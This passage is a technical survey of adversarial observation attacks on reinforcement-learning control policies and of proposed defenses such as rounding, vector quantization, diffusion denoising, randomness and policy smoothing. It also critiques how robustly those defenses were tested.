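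An optimal attacker could copy any one-step attack with the same budget, so it can never do worse. If a learned attacker leaves the policy with a higher return than a one-step attack does, its training has fallen short. Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced the return of a recurrent Walker2d policy to 1,523 with SA-RL, a learned attack, but to 1,259 with Robust Sarsa, a one-step attack, even though they trained 100 to 200 attackers against each policy and reported the strongest.

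### Attacks since 2024

Later work changes the attacker's constraints, the channel it attacks and the kind of victim. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) covers SA-RL and PA-AD along with two attacks from 2024: a temporally coupled attack, which exploits correlations between successive perturbations, and an illusory attack, which is trained end to end with dual ascent, a method for optimizing under a constraint. Constraints that link one step to the next enlarge the attacker's state. For example, if each perturbation may differ only slightly from the previous one, the attacker has to remember the previous perturbation, just as it has to track a defense's memory.

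The optimal-attacker result also holds when the attacker changes the victim's actions instead of its observations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on this result but notes that training such an attacker takes many additional samples, which is impractical in some applications. It instead uses a modified Bellman equation to estimate a policy's value under the worst allowed change of action. Robust training then needs fewer samples, but the estimate is a weaker test because it can be too high or too low and doesn't produce episodes in which the victim actually fails, as a trained attacker does.

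*CIVA* (2026) studies attacks on visual world-model agents, which learn to predict from images how their surroundings will develop. These agents usually carry an internal estimate of the situation from step to step, so a false image can still affect them after the images are correct again. An attacker therefore has to deal with both a large input and a memory. *CIVA* uses PA-AD as a baseline, but its appendix describes a single network that outputs the perturbation directly and learns from the negated reward. That is the design of SA-RL, and it lacks the director and actor that made PA-AD work on images. If the experiments follow that description, the baseline is probably weaker than the original PA-AD, and beating it is less impressive.

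### What the attacker has to model

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* calls SA-RL and PA-AD adaptive attack strategies. Under the stricter definition that Athalye and colleagues use, a learned attack is adaptive only if the attacker trains against the victim as it will run, including any defenses. An SA-RL attacker trained against a bare policy is therefore defense-unaware when an evaluator uses it against the same policy behind a filter.

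A one-step attack or PA-AD needs a usable gradient through the network and every component in front of it. SA-RL does not need the gradient, but it still has to train with those components running. For instance, a detector that hands control to a backup controller changes both the next state and the reward. An attacker has to trigger the alarm during training to learn whether the backup controller is easier to attack than the policy it replaces, and how many small perturbations it can send before the alarm sounds. Learning that number also requires tracking the detector's running score.

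The attacker must also account for future steps accurately. A critic that predicts the defended policy's return without an attack assigns 8 to *a*4, even if the attacker has modeled every filter and detector exactly. The attacker needs the return of the whole defended system under continued attack, which it can approximate only by attacking that system over complete episodes.

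## Do input transformations protect a policy or only hide its gradients?

An input transformation alters every observation before the policy receives it, as rounding did with the robot's knee sensor. It leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged and often takes little computing time. BPDA defeated most of the transformations proposed for image classifiers. Whether policies fare better depends on how much the transformation limits the changes an attacker can make to the policy's input, and on whether the attacks in the tests could find the changes that were still possible.

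*On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of this idea. It uses five simulated control tasks: controlling the walking robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, balancing a pendulum, and moving a robot arm (Reacher). Luu, Kang and colleagues trained every agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy together with critics, and applied the transformations only to the policy's input.

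### Rounding, clustering and denoising

Bit-depth reduction rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of a fixed bin width. The name comes from images, where fewer brightness levels need fewer bits. Readings have no standard range, so Luu and colleagues chose a bin width between 0.05 and 0.4 for each task.

Vector quantization replaces the whole observation with the nearest entry in a codebook, a stored list of typical states. The K-means algorithm chooses the entries to minimize the squared distances between the agent's states and their nearest entries. The codebooks had 100,000 to 500,000 entries, which is very coarse. An entry number out of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information, and Walker2d has 17 readings, so the policy receives less than one bit per reading. On Ant, it receives 19 bits for 111 readings. Even without an attack, this coarseness lowered the return on Ant from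 6,859 to 4,785. Training on Ant also took twice as long. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) proposes the same transformation and presents the work as the first study of input transformations as a defense in reinforcement learning.

A denoiser is a neural network that tries to reconstruct the original observation from an altered one. Luu and colleagues trained two kinds, a plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, on states saved during the agent's training and on copies altered by a minimum-Q attack. They added the denoiser after training, so the policy had learned from exact readings, whereas with rounding and quantization the policy had received only transformed readings from the start. Xiong and co-authors combined a denoiser with a detector, which raises the separate question of whether an attacker can get past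 the detector.

A bound on the damage an attack can do motivates all of these designs. If the policy's output changes at a limited rate, then

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-V^{\text{attack}}(s)\big]\;\le\;\zeta\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big\lVert T_{\text{train}}(s)-T_{\text{test}}(\hat s)\big\rVert_2$$

*V*(*s*) is the agent's expected return from state *s* without an attack, and *V*<sup>attack</sup>(*s*) is its expected return under the best attack. *T*<sub>train</sub> and *T*<sub>test</sub> are the transformations during training and deployment, and ζ is a constant. The attack therefore does little damage if the true state and every allowed false state look nearly the same after the transformation.

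Luu and colleagues expected denoisers to be vulnerable to an attacker who knows the whole system, because gradients pass through a denoiser's smooth network. They write that the strength of rounding and quantization "lies in their non-differential nature". Athalye and colleagues had concluded the opposite for classifiers, where such operations only shattered the gradients.

### Attacks with and without knowledge of the transformation

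Luu and colleagues ran random noise, action-difference, minimum-Q, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD attacks, each of them twice. In the first test, the attacker knew the policy's weights but computed the perturbation as if there were no transformation. In the second, the attacker also knew the transformation.

Vector quantization improved the average return over the undefended agent by 55% in the first test and 50% in the second. The gain from rounding fell from 31% to 20%. The gain from the two denoisers fell from about 25% to about 5%, which Luu and colleagues describe as similar to having no defense.

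These percentages understate how badly some defenses failed, because each average includes the returns without an attack and under random noise. The next table shows only the lowest return under any of the other four attacks.

| Defense | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacker ignores defense | Ant, attacker knows defense | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, attacker ignores defense | Walker2d, attacker knows defense |
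|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | −962 | −962 | 6,242 | 1,782 | 1,782 |
| Rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 719 | 6,266 | 5,651 | 4,019 |
| Vector quantization | 4,785 | 4,485 | 4,103 | 5,455 | 5,211 | 4,823 |
| Autoencoder | 6,002 | 1,384 | −154 | 6,211 | 3,280 | 3,011 |

On Ant, rounding kept only 11% of the agent's clean return against an attacker who knew about it. The 20% average gain on this task comes partly from the returns without an attack and under random noise, which stayed above 5,000. The autoencoder sometimes did worse than no defense. On the pendulum task, the action-difference attack reduced the undefended agent's return to 638 and the return of the agent with the autoencoder to 386. The autoencoder had learned to undo perturbations computed without it, and an attacker who includes it in the gradient computation produces different ones.

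Vector quantization is the exception, because it lost little return in either test. On Ant under PA-AD, it did far better than the alternatives, scoring 4,103 compared with 1,021 for an agent trained to respond smoothly to small changes in its input.

### What rounding does to the attacker's budget

On Walker2d, the bin width was 0.1 and the budget 0.05, as in the knee-sensor example. In the published procedure, the program perturbs the state before rounding it, so both numbers are in the same units. A reading between 0.30 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, but the attacker can raise it past 0.35 so that it rounds to 0.4. A reading between 0.25 and 0.30 can be lowered below 0.25 so that it rounds to 0.2. The attacker can therefore push nearly every reading into a neighboring bin, except one exactly in the middle of its bin, which is 0.05 from both boundaries. Each push into a neighboring bin changes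 the policy's input by 0.1, twice the budget.

More generally, suppose readings are spread evenly over bins of width *w*. The attacker can move a reading into another bin if the nearest boundary is less than ε away, which is true for a share of

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{w}\Big)$$

of the readings. In all five tasks, this share is 100%:

| Task | Bin width | Budget | Largest change in a rounded reading |
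|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The last column, which determines the right-hand side of the bound above, is the budget rounded up to a whole number of bins, so it is never smaller than the budget. For a given policy, rounding therefore never tightens the bound, and on Walker2d and Hopper it makes the bound twice as loose, so the theorem that motivates the defense gives no reason to expect rounding to help.

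Rounding does not reduce the attacker's average influence on a reading. Suppose the attacker can raise a reading on Walker2d by 0.05, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Half the time, the reading is in the upper half of its bin and the rounded value rises by 0.1. Otherwise, the rounded value stays the same. The average rise is therefore 0.05, the same as without rounding. This holds for every bin width, because wider bins make changes in the rounded value rarer but proportionally larger. If the policy responded linearly to each reading, rounding would not reduce the average effect of the attack.

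Real networks don't respond to input changes at a constant rate, and a policy trained on rounded readings may learn to depend less on small differences between them. Some of the gain that Luu and colleagues measured may therefore be real, but none of it comes from preventing the attacker from changing the readings. A joint angle on a walking robot also crosses many bin boundaries during an episode, so an attacker who plans ahead can wait until the reading that matters is close to a boundary.

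As in the knee-sensor example, the gradient disappears but the opportunity to attack does not, and here it extends to nearly every reading.

### BPDA against a policy

The attacks that accounted for vector quantization treated it as the identity function when computing gradients. This is called straight-through estimation in work on quantization, and it is the simplest form of BPDA. Luu and colleagues do not describe a backward pass for rounding, but the attacks must have had some usable gradient, because a zero gradient would have left the return close to its level without an attack.

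BPDA needs more care with a policy than with a classifier, because the attacker has to choose the objective. With the quantizer *T* and the identity as its stand-in, the gradient of the action-difference attack is

$$\nabla_{\hat s}\,D \;\approx\; \nabla_u\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid T(s))\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid u)\big)\Big|_{u=T(\hat s)}$$

where *D* measures how far the two action distributions differ. As long as the perturbation has not changed the quantizer's output, *u* equals *T*(*s*), and the two distributions are identical. *D* is then at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is zero as well. BPDA has replaced the derivative of the quantizer, but the objective is still flat.

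Starting the attack from random noise usually solves the problem when the defense rounds observations. On Walker2d, uniform noise within the budget moves about a quarter of the 17 readings into another bin, so at least one reading almost always changes. With vector quantization, the noise has to move the whole observation to a different codebook entry, or the attack cannot start. The minimum-Q attack doesn't have this problem, because the critic's estimate usually has a nonzero gradient even at the unchanged input.

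The results fit this explanation. When the attacker knew about the vector quantization defense, the minimum-Q attack produced lower returns than the action-difference attack on all five tasks. On Walker2d, the return was 5,560 under the action-difference attack, higher than the 5,455 without an attack. The differences on some tasks are small compared with the variation between runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

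Even the minimum-Q attack can get stuck. Suppose an observation has two readings and the codebook has three entries: A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The true state is (0.45, 0.2), so the quantizer outputs A, and the attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. Raising the first reading to 0.55 would make the quantizer output B, which would cause the policy to brake. But the attacker computes the gradient at A. If that gradient favors a higher second reading and a slightly lower first one, the attack moves to (0.35, 0.3). This uses the whole budget, but the quantizer still outputs A and the gradient stays the same, so the attack never reaches B.

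An attacker who knows the codebook doesn't need a gradient. The quantizer outputs entry *c<sub>j</sub>* for a false state *x* if no other entry is closer, which means

$$2\,(c_k-c_j)\cdot x \;\le\; \lVert c_k\rVert^2-\lVert c_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{for all } k$$

These conditions and the budget are linear in *x*, so a linear program can determine whether the attacker can reach a given entry. The attacker can list the reachable entries near the true state, run the policy on each one, and send a false state that leads to the action a critic rates worst. A learned attacker can choose from the same list to plan ahead.

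Rounded inputs are even easier to search on Hopper and Walker2d, where the budget is exactly half the bin width. The attacker can either leave each rounded reading as it is or move it to one particular neighbor. Apart from readings exactly in the middle of a bin, this gives 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible policy inputs per step on Hopper and 2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072 on Walker2d. An evaluator could find the best one-step attack on Hopper exactly by trying all 2,048.

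### Why the tests leave the question open

Luu and colleagues ran their gradient attacks for ten steps, with a step size of 0.1 on every task. On Walker2d, one step is twice the budget. On Reacher, ten steps in the same direction only just reach the edge of the budget. Luu and colleagues don't mention repeating an attack from several starting points. Ten steps had also been too few to test the ensemble of disagreeing classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The published formula for the action-difference attack starts at the true state, where the gradient is zero. The code must have differed from the formula, because the attack worked on undefended agents.

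Several results suggest that the attacks were weaker than they could have been. In six of the twenty comparisons for vector quantization, the attack that knew about the defense left the policy with a higher return than the attack that ignored it, although an attacker who knows about the defense could run both attacks and keep the stronger result. On Hopper, the action-difference attack on rounding has the same return and standard deviation in both tests (2,620 ± 695), so either knowing about the rounding made no difference or the same result appears twice.

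PA-AD did not find the best attack against vector quantization, although it should have been the strongest test because Luu and colleagues trained it on the full policy, including the transformation. The policy kept higher returns under PA-AD than under Robust Sarsa on Hopper (2,634 versus 2,369) and than under the minimum-Q attack on Walker2d (5,193 versus 4,823). PA-AD's actor depends on a gradient through the quantizer and can get stuck in the same way as the other attacks.

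Luu and colleagues did not test their defenses against SA-RL, which needs no gradient, though there is a small doubt about this. They describe PA-AD as a network that takes in the state and generates the false state, which is how SA-RL works, but they also write that they followed the original PA-AD setup, and they classify SA-RL separately as a black-box attack. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on their defenses since.

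The evidence against rounding is stronger than the evidence for vector quantization. Rounding failed on Ant under fairly weak attacks. Vector quantization may well provide some real protection, since an attacker with a small budget can probably reach few entries of such a coarse codebook. But most of the attacks used to measure the 50% gain relied on a gradient that can be misleading or zero, so the gain may overstate that protection.

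### Inferring the true state

Other defenses try to recover the true state. Many use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data. Training adds noise to clean examples in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse each step. The defense then runs some of these reverse steps on the altered observation, which should make it resemble the clean training data.

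Yang and Xu's diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) also conditions its model on recent observations, and it works with an already trained policy. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP had proven robust to random noise and to action-difference and minimum-Q attacks, neither of which learns over whole episodes. The same paper found that DMBP depends on a true initial state and that users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise.

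Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built the uncertainty about the true state into the policy itself. (They are Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, not the Yanchao Sun and Ruijie Zheng who worked on PA-AD.) Their agent keeps a belief *M*, a set of states it might currently be in, and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\pi(\hat s)=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\bar s\in M} Q(\bar s,a)$$

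At first, *M* contains every state within the budget of the reported state. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from *M* and keeps only those within the budget of the newly reported state.

Suppose an agent moves along a line and the attacker can misreport its position by up to 0.5. The first report is 3.0, so the agent is between 2.5 and 3.5. It moves 0.5 to the right and must now be between 3.0 and 4.0. If the next report is 4.2, the agent must also be between 3.7 and 4.7, so it is between 3.7 and 4.0. By changing its error abruptly, the attacker has narrowed the range of possible positions from 1.0 to 0.3.

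An attacker who knows about the belief would keep the error constant. If the true positions are 3.3 and then 3.8, it reports 3.0 and then 3.5. The second report allows positions between 3.0 and 4.0, which is what the agent already believed, so the belief does not shrink. The agent never rules out the true position, but it learns nothing new after the first report. According to Sun and Zheng, developing an attacker that exploits or manipulates the belief is an open problem.

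The exact calculation is only possible in small environments. For a simulated grid with a goal and a bomb, Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network to generate 30 guesses of the true state from the history. For Atari games, they used a diffusion model that generates four cleaned versions of each image without using the history. They argue that ordinary attacks on images produce screens that could not occur in the game. In Pong, for example, a white bar always has a brightness of 236, but an attack that can change each pixel by up to 15 levels can give the bar's pixels any brightness from 221 to 251. The diffusion model was trained only on clean screens, so it moves such pixels back toward their usual values.

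The results against PA-AD look strong. In Pong, with a budget of 15/255, the attack reduced the score of a DQN agent trained for smoothness to −20, while the version with the diffusion model scored 19.3. In the grid world, the agent with the belief scored 172 under PA-AD with a budget of 0.1 and 163 without an attack. This difference is smaller than the standard deviations of about 20 points, so the attack had no measurable effect. The slower version of the diffusion defense processed 6.6 frames per second in Pong, and a faster one processed 93.

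It is unclear how much these attackers knew. During training, the simulated attacker used PGD against the network's preferred action and ignored the belief and the diffusion steps. Sun and Zheng don't say whether the PA-AD attacker used in the final tests was trained against the complete system. A gradient attack on the diffusion version would have to backpropagate through as many as 30 denoising steps and use EOT to average over their random draws, but the paper doesn't describe either.

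Sun and Zheng, however, tuned the defense to the attack. They used the same policy against every budget, but the slower version ran 10 denoising steps against small budgets and 30 against the largest. For the faster version, they chose settings for each combination of game, attack and budget. In Pong with a budget of 15 levels, for example, it added noise of 10 levels before cleaning when it faced PGD, but only one level when it faced the attack by Huang and colleagues. A deployed agent wouldn't know which attack was coming. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* likewise tried a range of diffusion steps for DMBP at test time and reported the best results. Both practices reverse the order of an adaptive evaluation, in which the defense is fixed first and the attack is then tuned to it.

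### False images that look real

A year later, Sun and Zheng and two co-authors broke both diffusion defenses with their own attack, SHIFT, which uses a diffusion model to generate the false observation (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*). They trained the model on clean episodes to produce the next image from the preceding images and actions. During the attack, SHIFT adjusts the image at every denoising step so that the policy chooses an action with a lower Q-value in the true state. A separate autoencoder keeps the image close to what the game can produce.

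SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history and changes a detail, for example by removing a pedestrian from a driver's view. SHIFT-I continues from the false history the agent has already received, so it can lead the agent through an imaginary episode, such as one where the car has already passed the crosswalk. The table shows average returns when the attacker altered every observation, except in the no-attack column, which shows the undefended agent's return. DP-DQN is Sun and Zheng's diffusion defense.

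| Game | No attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 220 | 0 | 240 | 0 |

The Freeway scores of about 22 under SHIFT-O are only slightly better than those of an agent that ignores what it observes. The player has to get a chicken across a busy road, and Sun and Zheng had noted that always moving forward scores about 21.

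SHIFT-I resembles the attack that keeps the position error constant. A defense that compares each image with recent ones will not detect the manipulation if the attacker supplied those too. Sun, Liu and colleagues point out that a single true observation would expose the imaginary episode. DMBP relies on a true initial state, but both history-based models used only the last four steps, so that state would soon drop out of the history.

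However, SHIFT doesn't stay within the budget the defenses were designed for. Adding a car to a Freeway screen changes only a few pixels, but probably by far more than 15 brightness levels. SHIFT-O's images still scored 0.999 on a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, which is higher than PGD's images scored with a budget of a single level. The attack shows that a limit on each pixel poorly describes what a realistic attacker could do with images, but not that the defenses fail within that limit.

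On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 points under both PGD and PA-AD with a budget of 15 levels, roughly its score without an attack. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks within such a limit can't change the meaning of an image, so a diffusion model can restore it. The attacks may instead have failed because they weren't optimized against the cleaning step. The threat model gives the attacker access to all defenses, but Sun, Liu and colleagues don't say whether PGD and PA-AD used that access, or whether SHIFT's gradient passes through the defender's diffusion model. To optimize against the cleaning step, an attack within the budget would have to average its gradients over the step's random draws, or learn over whole episodes with the step running. No such attack on DP-DQN or DMBP appears to have been published.

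## Does randomness in the policy stop an attacker who allows for it?

An attacker with white-box access to a deterministic policy can compute exactly which action a false observation will trigger, but not if the agent draws fresh random numbers at every step. The randomness also makes gradients noisy. For image classifiers this was usually the larger effect, since most of the robustness disappeared once attackers averaged over the draws with EOT. According to *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021), defenses that rely on randomness work against attackers who lack full knowledge of the model but fail against white-box attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that randomness rarely helps a defense that has no principled use for it. Reinforcement learning offers such a use in states that the attacker can make indistinguishable.

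### Where the randomness enters

Many policies sample their actions. A PPO policy for a robot, for instance, outputs a bell curve over torques and draws from it, so the same observation can lead to different actions. A defender can also add random noise to the network's weights, which gives a slightly different network at every draw, or add noise to each observation before the policy receives it. (Choosing at random among several separately trained policies is a further option, which depends on how far their weaknesses overlap.)

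In each case, it matters whether the attacker can learn the draw before choosing the perturbation. This can happen if the random number generator starts from a guessable seed, or if the agent keeps one draw for a whole episode and its actions reveal it.

Suppose a flaw in the policy makes the robot brake whenever the knee sensor reading it receives rounds to 0.35. The true reading is 0.37, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.05. The defense adds either 0.03 or −0.03 to the reading, each half the time.

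| Attacker | Reading sent | Reading the policy receives | Robot brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.34 or 0.40 | never |
| Ignores the noise | 0.35 | 0.32 or 0.38 | never |
| Averages over the noise | 0.38 | 0.35 or 0.41 | half the time |
| Knows the draw | 0.32 or 0.38, whichever fits | 0.35 | always |

The noise does protect against the attacker who averages, because no single false reading works for both draws. Testing with an attacker who doesn't account for the noise overstates this protection, since the result suggests that the robot never brakes. An attacker who knows the draw faces a deterministic policy and doesn't need to average.

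### EOT for a policy

Let ω be the random draw and π<sub>ω</sub>(*ŝ*) the action that the agent takes if it receives *ŝ* and the draw is ω. An attacker who doesn't know ω looks for the false observation with the lowest action value on average:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[Q(s,\pi_\omega(\hat s))\big]\;\approx\;\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}Q\big(s,\pi_{\omega_i}(\hat s)\big)$$

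This is the minimum-Q attack combined with EOT, using *k* new random draws at every gradient step. The critic should estimate the return of the randomized policy, not the policy without noise. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the attacker also needs the softmax approximation that Huang and colleagues used for DQN.

If a policy samples from a short list of actions, the attacker can compute the average over them exactly, without sampling, because the network outputs the probability of each action, as in the example with four actions. If the policy samples torques from a bell curve, the attacker shifts the center of the curve, and the sampled torques scatter around the new center. When the action value changes roughly linearly across the width of the curve, the harm from torques above and below the center averages out to the harm at the center, so sampling provides no protection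 on average.

There is little published evidence on sampled actions. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) trained policies that sample their torques but tested them with sampling switched off. Attacking the same trained policy with and without sampling would show how much sampling contributes to its robustness.

An attacker who uses too few draws can get the direction of the attack wrong. Suppose the gradient for one sensor reading varies between draws, with a standard deviation four times its mean. The fast gradient sign method moves the reading by the full budget in the direction of the estimated gradient. If the draws follow a bell curve, the results are as follows.

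| Draws averaged | Chance that the direction is right | Average movement in the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% of the budget |
| 4 | 69% | 38% |
| 16 | 84% | 68% |
| 64 | 98% | 95% |

The policy has the same weakness in all four rows of the table. A single-sample attack uses only a fifth of its budget effectively, so the policy appears more robust than it is. PGD with a new draw at each step partly corrects this, because steps in opposite directions cancel out. But an attacker who reuses one draw for all steps is attacking a network the agent will probably never use. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attacks on randomized classifiers typically used 10 to 30 draws, and argues that a fair test needs enough draws to approximate the defended model's true average. With the numbers in the table, 16 draws would still waste about a third of the budget.

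### Why a learned adversary already averages

An adversary that trains on the victim's return doesn't need a separate EOT step. The victim makes new draws in every training episode, so the adversary learns perturbations that lower the return on average. In terms of the SA-MDP, the noise becomes part of the attacker's transition probability:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[p(s'\mid s,\pi_\omega(\hat s))\big]$$

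The attacker's problem is therefore still an ordinary MDP. The average also covers the later steps, which the one-step formula covers only through the critic. So SA-RL works without changes against sampled actions, weight noise and observation noise. The noise does make returns vary more, so training and testing require more episodes. PA-AD needs EOT, however, because its actor follows the victim's gradient.

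All of this assumes that the victim makes a new random draw at every step. If it keeps a draw for longer, the draw becomes part of *m*, the information the victim carries between steps. An attacker with memory can then infer it from the victim's actions and adapt.

### Noise in the weights

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested whether weight noise makes DQN agents more robust. They used NoisyNet, an existing method for making agents explore, which adds noise to a learned mean for each affected weight. The noise is a random number multiplied by a learned scale. They trained two ordinary and two noisy agents for each of three Atari games, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256. They ran both white-box and black-box attacks,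 computing the black-box perturbations on a copy trained to imitate the victim.

The attacks hurt the noisy agents less than the ordinary ones in all three games, most clearly when the attacks were black-box. In a separate experiment, Behzadan and Munir perturbed the screens while the agents were learning. The ordinary agents' scores fell steadily. The noisy agents' scores fell less, and in the game Assault the noisy agent was almost unaffected. They plot these results but don't give the numerical scores.

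The black-box results agree with findings for classifiers, where randomness interferes with attacks carried over from another network. The white-box results are weaker evidence. Behzadan and Munir don't describe any averaging over the weight noise, and a noisy gradient weakens single-step attacks like theirs the most. They also don't say whether the noise stayed on during the white-box test. If it was off, the agents were deterministic, and any added robustness came from training. Even if it was on, training can shrink the learned noise scales until the noise hardly affects the agent's choices.

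An attacker could adapt to such an agent simply by sampling *k* sets of weights, computing a gradient for each and following the average, or by training an adversary with SA-RL against the noisy agent. Behzadan and Munir tried neither, so their experiments can't show whether the agent is robust or only has a noisy gradient.

### Two states that look alike

In some situations, a random policy is better than any deterministic one, however good the attack. Suppose an episode has a single step and starts in state L or state R. Moving left in L or right in R earns 1 point, and the other move earns nothing. The two states are so similar that the attacker can make either look like the other.

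Let *p* be the probability that the policy moves left when it receives L, and *q* the probability that it moves left when it receives R. In state L, the attacker shows whichever observation makes a left move less likely, and in state R it shows whichever makes a left move more likely. The expected returns are

$$\tilde V(L)=\min(p,q),\qquad \tilde V(R)=1-\max(p,q)$$

For a deterministic policy, *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1. If they differ, the attacker can cause the wrong move in both states, so both returns are 0. If they are equal, the policy always moves the same way and earns 0 in one of the two states. Every deterministic policy therefore earns 0 from its worse starting state.

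The two returns add up to 1 − |*p* − *q*|, which is at most 1, so the smaller one is at most 1/2. A policy reaches 1/2 in both states only if *p* = *q* = 1/2, that is, if it ignores the observation and flips a fair coin. EOT can't reduce this return, because the average in its objective is 1/2 for every false observation. The gradient is zero because no perturbation does any harm, whereas a rounding defense can have a zero gradient even when harmful perturbations exist. Even knowing how the coin will land doesn't help the attacker, because the observation doesn't affect the move.

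When nobody attacks, the coin-flip policy earns 1/2, while a policy that moves left in L and right in R earns 1. The coin flip also beats a fixed choice only in the worse starting state. If L and R are equally likely, a policy that always moves left earns 1/2 on average too. Always moving left becomes a weakness if the start is usually R, or if an attacker in a longer episode can lead the agent to R.

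In an ordinary MDP, for every random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that this is not always true in an SA-MDP. They used their three-state example in the proof, in which a coin flip earned 50 from each state, but the two-state example is enough. A deterministic policy that matched the coin flip would have to earn at least 1/2 from both states, and every deterministic policy earns 0 from one of them.

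Randomness is useful here because there is no compromise between left and right, but torques often allow one. Suppose the best torque is 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and the agent's loss is the squared distance between its torque and the best one. An agent that always applies 0 loses 1 point in either state. An agent that chooses between 1 and −1 by coin flip loses 0 or 4 points, 2 on average. Randomness is more likely to help in decisions such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, where the middle course is the worst.

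The budget also has to be large enough to make the two states look alike. Moving the ball in Pong means turning dark pixels bright, which takes a much larger change than the usual budgets allow. The attacked observation therefore still shows where the ball is, and a deterministic policy could in principle use that information. By contrast, sensor readings of 0.30 and 0.35 can be indistinguishable with a budget of 0.05. Weight noise and observation noise affect the agent's choices whether or not an attacker can make states look alike, including in states where a fixed choice would be safe.

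### Policy smoothing

Adding noise to the observations can also give a mathematical guarantee. Cohen and co-authors had shown this for classifiers with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extended the method to agents. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation, and the policy acts on this single noisy copy.

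This threat model gives the attacker a total budget *B* for the whole episode, instead of the usual limit on each reading. The total is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker can spread the budget evenly or use it all on a few important steps.

Suppose the agent's return reaches some threshold with probability *p* when nobody attacks. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under any attack within the budget, this probability is at least

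$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*. If *p* is 90%, the guarantee is 78% for *B*/σ = 0.5, 61% for *B*/σ = 1 and 24% for *B*/σ = 2. The guarantee depends only on how much the inputs overlap with and without the attack, so it holds for any policy and any environment. A shift that is small compared with the noise leaves the policy with nearly the same inputs as before, at nearly the same frequencies.

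For a classifier, the proof compares two Gaussian distributions with the same shape, one centered on the original image and one on the altered image. The same argument would work for an episode if the attacker fixed all its perturbations in advance. One could join the observations into one long vector, and the attack would shift the vector's distribution without changing its shape.

A real attacker can react to earlier noise. Suppose an episode has two steps with one reading each. The attacker leaves the first reading alone and watches the agent's action, which reveals whether the noise was positive or negative. If it was positive, the attacker raises the second reading, and otherwise lowers it. In a plot of the first noisy reading against the second, the points form a round cloud without an attack. With the attack, the right half moves up and the left half moves down. This distribution is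 not a shifted Gaussian, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by showing that reacting doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. They use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests, to identify the worst possible set of successful episodes, which are those that the attack makes rarest compared with how often they normally occur. The probability of this set under attack is a lower limit on the probability of success for every game and policy with the same *p*.

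The proof then simplifies the attacker in stages. Replacing any random choices with the most harmful ones gives a deterministic attacker that is at least as strong. The proof can also assume that the attacker uses its whole budget. For any particular history, the last perturbation is then a fixed vector. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the length of this vector affects the worst-case probability, and the proof can point it along the first coordinate. Its length is the remaining budget, which is fixed once the attacker has chosen the previous perturbation. Given the history before them, the last two perturbations therefore form a fixed vector, and the proof can move all of its length to the earlier step.

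Repeating this from the end of the episode to the start produces an attacker that spends the entire budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. It doesn't react to anything, so its noisy inputs form a shifted Gaussian and the classifier formula applies. This attacker is used to calculate the worst case over all games, and is not the best attack on an actual game. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game that reaches the limit exactly, so improving the guarantee requires assumptions about the environment or the policy.

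The proof holds even if the attacker knows all earlier noise and the current state, but it assumes that the attacker chooses each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. It therefore doesn't cover the attacker in the last row of the knee-sensor table.

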